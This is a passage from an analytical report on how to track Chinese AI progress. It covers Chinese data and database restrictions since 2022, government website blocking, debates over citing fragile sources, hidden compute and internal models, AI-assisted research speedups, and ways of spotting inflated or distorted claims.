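Forecasting in 2023 that the gap would stay at about seven months would have beaten most of the forecasts in the table. That forecast would have been wrong by at most seven months on Epoch's index, and usually by less. Choosing seven requires hindsight, but the comparison shows that the more elaborate arguments added little. An analyst who predicts a large change should explain why the gap will leave the range of four to 14 months.

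Better evidence would require forecasts with a named test, a date and a probability. An invented example is "a 40% chance that a publicly available Chinese model will score at least 368 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index by 1 June 2027". One such forecast would prove very little about the forecaster. If 20 forecasts were each given a 70% probability, about 14 should come true, and if only eight did, that would be a good reason to stop trusting the method.

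## How sources are closed, hidden or distorted

Analysts can use test scores to track Chinese AI only while developers let outsiders use their models. Most other methods depend on Chinese records, and foreign analysts have lost access to some of those since 2022.

### How access shrank

Chinese authorities were publishing less even before the big databases closed. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024) cites a MERICS finding that Chinese ministries published 88% of their top-level policy documents in 2015 but only 68% in 2022. From 2021, the courts put only a fraction of their rulings online.

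On 1 September 2022, China's internet regulator, the CAC, began requiring reviews of major data exports. The table shows what foreign users had lost by mid-2023, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* and, for Wind, BNN Bloomberg (2023).

| Database | Main content | What foreign users lost |
|---|---|---|
| CNKI | Academic publications | Theses, conference papers, census data, statistical yearbooks |
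| Wind | Financial and company data | The company register |
| Qichacha | Company records | All access without a Chinese phone number |
| Tianyancha | Company records | All access from outside mainland China |

The companies and their customers mostly cited the new rules. Kyoto University Library's *Suspension of the use of Chinese Doctoral and Master Dissertation* (2023) gave them as the reason its readers would lose access to CNKI's theses on 1 April 2023. A Wind salesperson told a user in Hong Kong that the law on data transfers prevented Wind from showing who owned shares in a business, according to the Reuters story in ThePrint.

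In May 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported another cause of the restrictions, citing unnamed people who had consulted with Chinese authorities. They said that American think-tank studies based on public data had alarmed senior officials, and that the campaign to restrict foreign access began in earnest afterwards (quoted in Schneider and Zhang, 2023, *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*). In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China had told data providers to limit access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks.

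The sources mentioned two CSET publications: *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 study of the PLA's access to American-designed chips, and a catalogue of Chinese talent programmes. They also mentioned 2019 testimony to a congressional commission by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. CSET confirmed that it had received notice of changes to its CNKI access in March, but its spokeswoman said it did not know what had triggered the restrictions, according to Taipei Times (2023).

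The studies may well have hastened the restrictions, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. The decline started earlier, and the export rules covered far more than the records that think tanks used. CNKI also restored much of its foreign service a year later, even though CSET had kept publishing.

### What is open in 2026

California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) reported that the University of California had regained access to CNKI's theses, census data and yearbooks by April 2024. CNKI had also removed some journal articles to check their copyright. Some journals on national security remained closed to foreigners, according to Victor.

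Overseas access to company records was only partly restored. The South China Morning Post reported that Qichacha had passed the CAC's export review and announced an overseas version, starting with business customers in Singapore and Hong Kong. In November 2025 a competitor, Aiqicha, still displayed a notice that it did not support access from outside mainland China.

Procurement notices are still surprisingly available, given that the CAC's 2023 instruction named them. McFaul and Bresnick used PLA notices from as late as 2026. But individual tenders do go offline.

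Chinese government websites have become harder to reach from outside mainland China. In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites in November 2025. He sent requests through home internet connections in 14 places and tried each site up to three times. From Shanghai, 91.3% of the sites loaded. About two-thirds loaded from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and fewer than half from everywhere else tested.

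Most of these failures were probably not deliberate. Requests to nearly 40% of the sites timed out, mainly in regions far from China's international internet gateways, and Brussee attributes this largely to poor connections. From the United States, he found clear blocking at 1,125 sites, or 8.3%. He estimated that the true figure could be 10.5%, because some sites that timed out may also block foreigners. His estimate applies the blocking rate among all sites to those that timed out, but using the rate among only the sites his requests reached would give about 12%.

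Blocking varies by province. Anhui has consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022, which affects anyone studying local support for iFlytek, an AI company in the provincial capital, Hefei. Jiangxi blocked its provincial sites in early 2025 and later reopened them. An analyst who can't open a page should therefore try again from several places, including Hong Kong, before concluding that someone has hidden it. An explicit refusal from the server is much better evidence of blocking than a page that never loads.

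Some documents also disappear for everyone. *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (Messingschlager, 2026) cites a study by Brussee which found that only about 80% of links to policy documents still worked after two years. At that rate, half the links would be dead in about six years. Availability differs between policies on daily life and policies on national security, so a count of surviving documents could suggest that official interest in a sensitive subject had fallen when it had grown.

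Analysts fill the gaps with archived pages, commercial datasets, foreign trade records and satellite images. Some use a virtual private network (VPN) to connect through a Chinese address, but most established VPN services have no servers in mainland China. Sellers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, offer material from the closed databases. Buying it may breach the databases' terms or Chinese law, and if it does, the material no longer meets the usual definition of open-source intelligence.

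The legal risk has also grown. China's revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data related to national security without clearly defining them. A revised secrecy law, in force since May 2024, added a vague category of "work secrets". These laws are most dangerous for people in China and for researchers with family there.

The database restrictions have done limited damage to research on frontier developers. They mostly affect ownership research, theses and local policy, while the best evidence on DeepSeek came from model weights and papers. A policy shift away from releasing them would do more harm. In October 2026, the CNAS page for *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) carried a notice of a newer article that described China's draft export controls as a potential shift away from open-weight models.

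### Should analysts name their sources?

In 2023, China specialists criticised two Washington think tanks for citing Chinese sources that Chinese authorities then restricted. Victor, a former senior China analyst at the US Defense Department, suggests the government protect fragile public sources much as it protects secret ones. He adds that few China scholars want to change how they cite sources. Mark Witzke of the research firm Rhodium Group told The China Project that researchers shouldn't hold back, since someone will eventually use any data that is open.

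CSET researchers replied in Time that closing data strengthens commentators who assume the worst about China, which could lead to wasteful spending and unnecessary crises. CNAS similarly argued that both countries need more information to avoid miscalculation. These are good arguments for China to keep its data open, but they don't address the critics' question of whether naming a source makes Beijing more likely to close it.

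There is some evidence that Chinese authorities restrict public sources in response to foreign open-source research. Brussee cites a 2018 article about foreign open-source intelligence on the website of China's state secrets agency, and a 2022 cabinet document that warned that combining public data could leak secrets. In his most specific example, the UN human rights office used Chinese government websites for its 2022 report on Xinjiang. The authorities took several of the sources offline and later restored them without the sensitive passages.

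But CSET published studies of PLA procurement in 2021 and 2022, and its researchers could still collect new notices in 2026. The blocking of government websites also follows how provinces and cities run their servers, with no obvious link to which pages foreigners have cited.

A fair test of whether citation leads to documents disappearing would compare cited documents with similar uncited ones, but neither side offers such a comparison. If, hypothetically, 30 of 100 cited documents and 20 of 100 uncited ones disappeared within two years, citation could account for about ten of the 30 losses. Without the uncited group, a critic would blame citation for all 30.

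The claim that open data prevent miscalculation is also hard to test. CSET's researchers point to the aluminium tubes that American officials wrongly took as evidence of an Iraqi nuclear programme before the 2003 war. That case shows that a bad assessment can do harm, but not that more public data would have prevented the mistake. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a better example. The model was open to testing, so two governments could publish evidence within a week that the American lead had not disappeared. The argument has limits, though, because Washington overlooked DeepSeek's papers even though they were public.

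Citing a document probably endangers it if the subject is very sensitive, and makes little difference otherwise. Instead of publishing a link or asking readers for blind trust, an analyst can save the document and publish its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. Other researchers can then inspect the file privately and confirm that it is the one the analyst held when the hash was published. A matching hash does not prove that the document is genuine, so at least one of the researchers should also check where it came from.

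### What never becomes public

A developer can use a model internally for months without telling anyone. A preview shows the minimum time between having a model and releasing it. DeepSeek previewed an early version of R1 two months before the full release, so it had a working reasoning model at least that long before outsiders could download one. Developers also sometimes test unreleased models under code names on public comparison sites. These clues reveal only models that a company intends to show. If it keeps its best model for its own staff, public estimates of the capability gap will make the company look weaker than it is.

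Outsiders can test the answers of closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max but can't examine their weights. Alibaba can change the model without changing its name, so testers should record the date, keep the full answers and repeat a fixed set of questions every few weeks. A sudden change in the results suggests a different model or different settings. Prices and response speeds give a rough idea of a model's size, but a discount or faster chips can make a model look smaller than it is.

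Computing power rented abroad is the hardest of the three to see. The chips never enter China, so they don't appear in Chinese customs data or tenders. Trade records may show that a data centre in Malaysia imported Nvidia servers, but not who uses them. Even the US government seems to have had incomplete information. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that Commerce Department enforcement staff had begun to list the countries where Chinese companies rented such chips, and were separately listing countries with black markets that send chips into China.

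Three months later, The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve chips overseas before Washington tightened the rules. Its three unnamed sources would not identify the main company involved, a large cloud provider. The story is plausible, but an outsider cannot use it to estimate any developer's computing power.

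The American rules on remote access that followed in November may create more records, since suppliers will have to apply for licences, but those records will go to the Commerce Department and may never become public. The best public evidence will probably still come from companies that have to disclose large contracts, as MiniMax does for its payments to Alibaba.

### AI that speeds up the developers' own research

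AI models can now write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If they greatly speed up research at a Chinese developer, its next models could arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Outsiders have little direct evidence of whether this is happening. Job advertisements for AI coding work are weak evidence, because developers also need such staff to build products for customers.

Company statements are more direct, though companies also use them as advertising. In 2026, for example, MiniMax promoted its M2.7 model as having helped with its own development. Such a statement is fair evidence that the company's researchers use the model, but it does not show how much time they save.

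A precise figure for how much code AI writes can still mislead readers about how much faster research has become. Suppose a developer announces that AI writes 80% of its code, and that coding used to take 40% of the time needed for a research project but is now five times faster. Coding now takes 8% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the project takes 68% as long as before, which makes research about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI made coding instant, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Chinese developers that are short of chips may gain less, because they spend more of their time waiting for experiments to run.

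A technical report would reveal more if it compared the same research task with and without AI, and gave the staff hours, computing power and failure rate for each. Readers would still have to ask how the company chose the task, because a report on one successful project would not show how often AI agents waste researchers' time on others.

Outsiders can also give a released model research tasks, such as making a training program run faster, and compare its results with those of human engineers. This shows how capable the developer's AI tools are at a minimum, since the developer may have a stronger model in-house or use American ones. It does not show how widely the developer's staff use these tools.

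The pace of releases is weaker evidence. Moonshot released four Kimi models between January and October 2026. AI-assisted research could explain the short gaps, but so could more staff, more chips or a decision to release smaller improvements. Zhipu's accounts do not show how much its researchers spend on AI agents. None of this evidence is enough to estimate how much AI speeds up research at any Chinese developer.

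### Deliberate distortion

Some public information is deliberately misleading. The table lists a warning sign and a useful check for each of four common kinds.

| Distortion | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated claims | A record or a huge parameter count, but no model that outsiders can use | Wait for access, then test the specific ability claimed |
| Tuning to tests | Scores fall much more than competitors' scores on unfamiliar questions | Write new questions after the model's release |
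| State publicity | Many outlets use the same wording and name no independent source | Find the original document and recalculate its figures |
| Silence about hardware | A detailed paper leaves out the chips | Compare the weights, job advertisements and company filings |

None of these signs proves intent to deceive. A company may announce a model early because it expects to finish it soon, and a new test may be harder than the old one. Comparison with competitors helps account for a harder test. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 19 points lower on CAISI's private coding test than on the public one, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 30 points lower, so only the 11-point difference needs an explanation specific to DeepSeek.

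State publicity can still be informative because, as Victor points out, tight control of the Chinese media makes them a good guide to what the Party wants people to believe. If state outlets suddenly praise a developer, an analyst can reasonably infer official approval, but not that its model is good. Popularity on Chinese social media is a poor check on such praise. Research cited by Victor found that 40% of the content in "trending" videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, came from the Party or state media.

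The audit by Ríos and colleagues showed that developers of open-weight models in general commonly don't disclose their hardware, so not disclosing it is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Chinese developers have additional reasons to withhold this information, because American officials may investigate them for using restricted chips, and McFaul and Bresnick report that Beijing has issued guidance to limit their use of foreign chips.

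The same guidance gives developers a reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese chips. As with Zhipu's cluster of Chinese chips, an announcement that a model "runs on" Huawei hardware does not show which chips the developer used to train it. Analysts should look for statements specifically about training and about how much of the work was done on Chinese chips.
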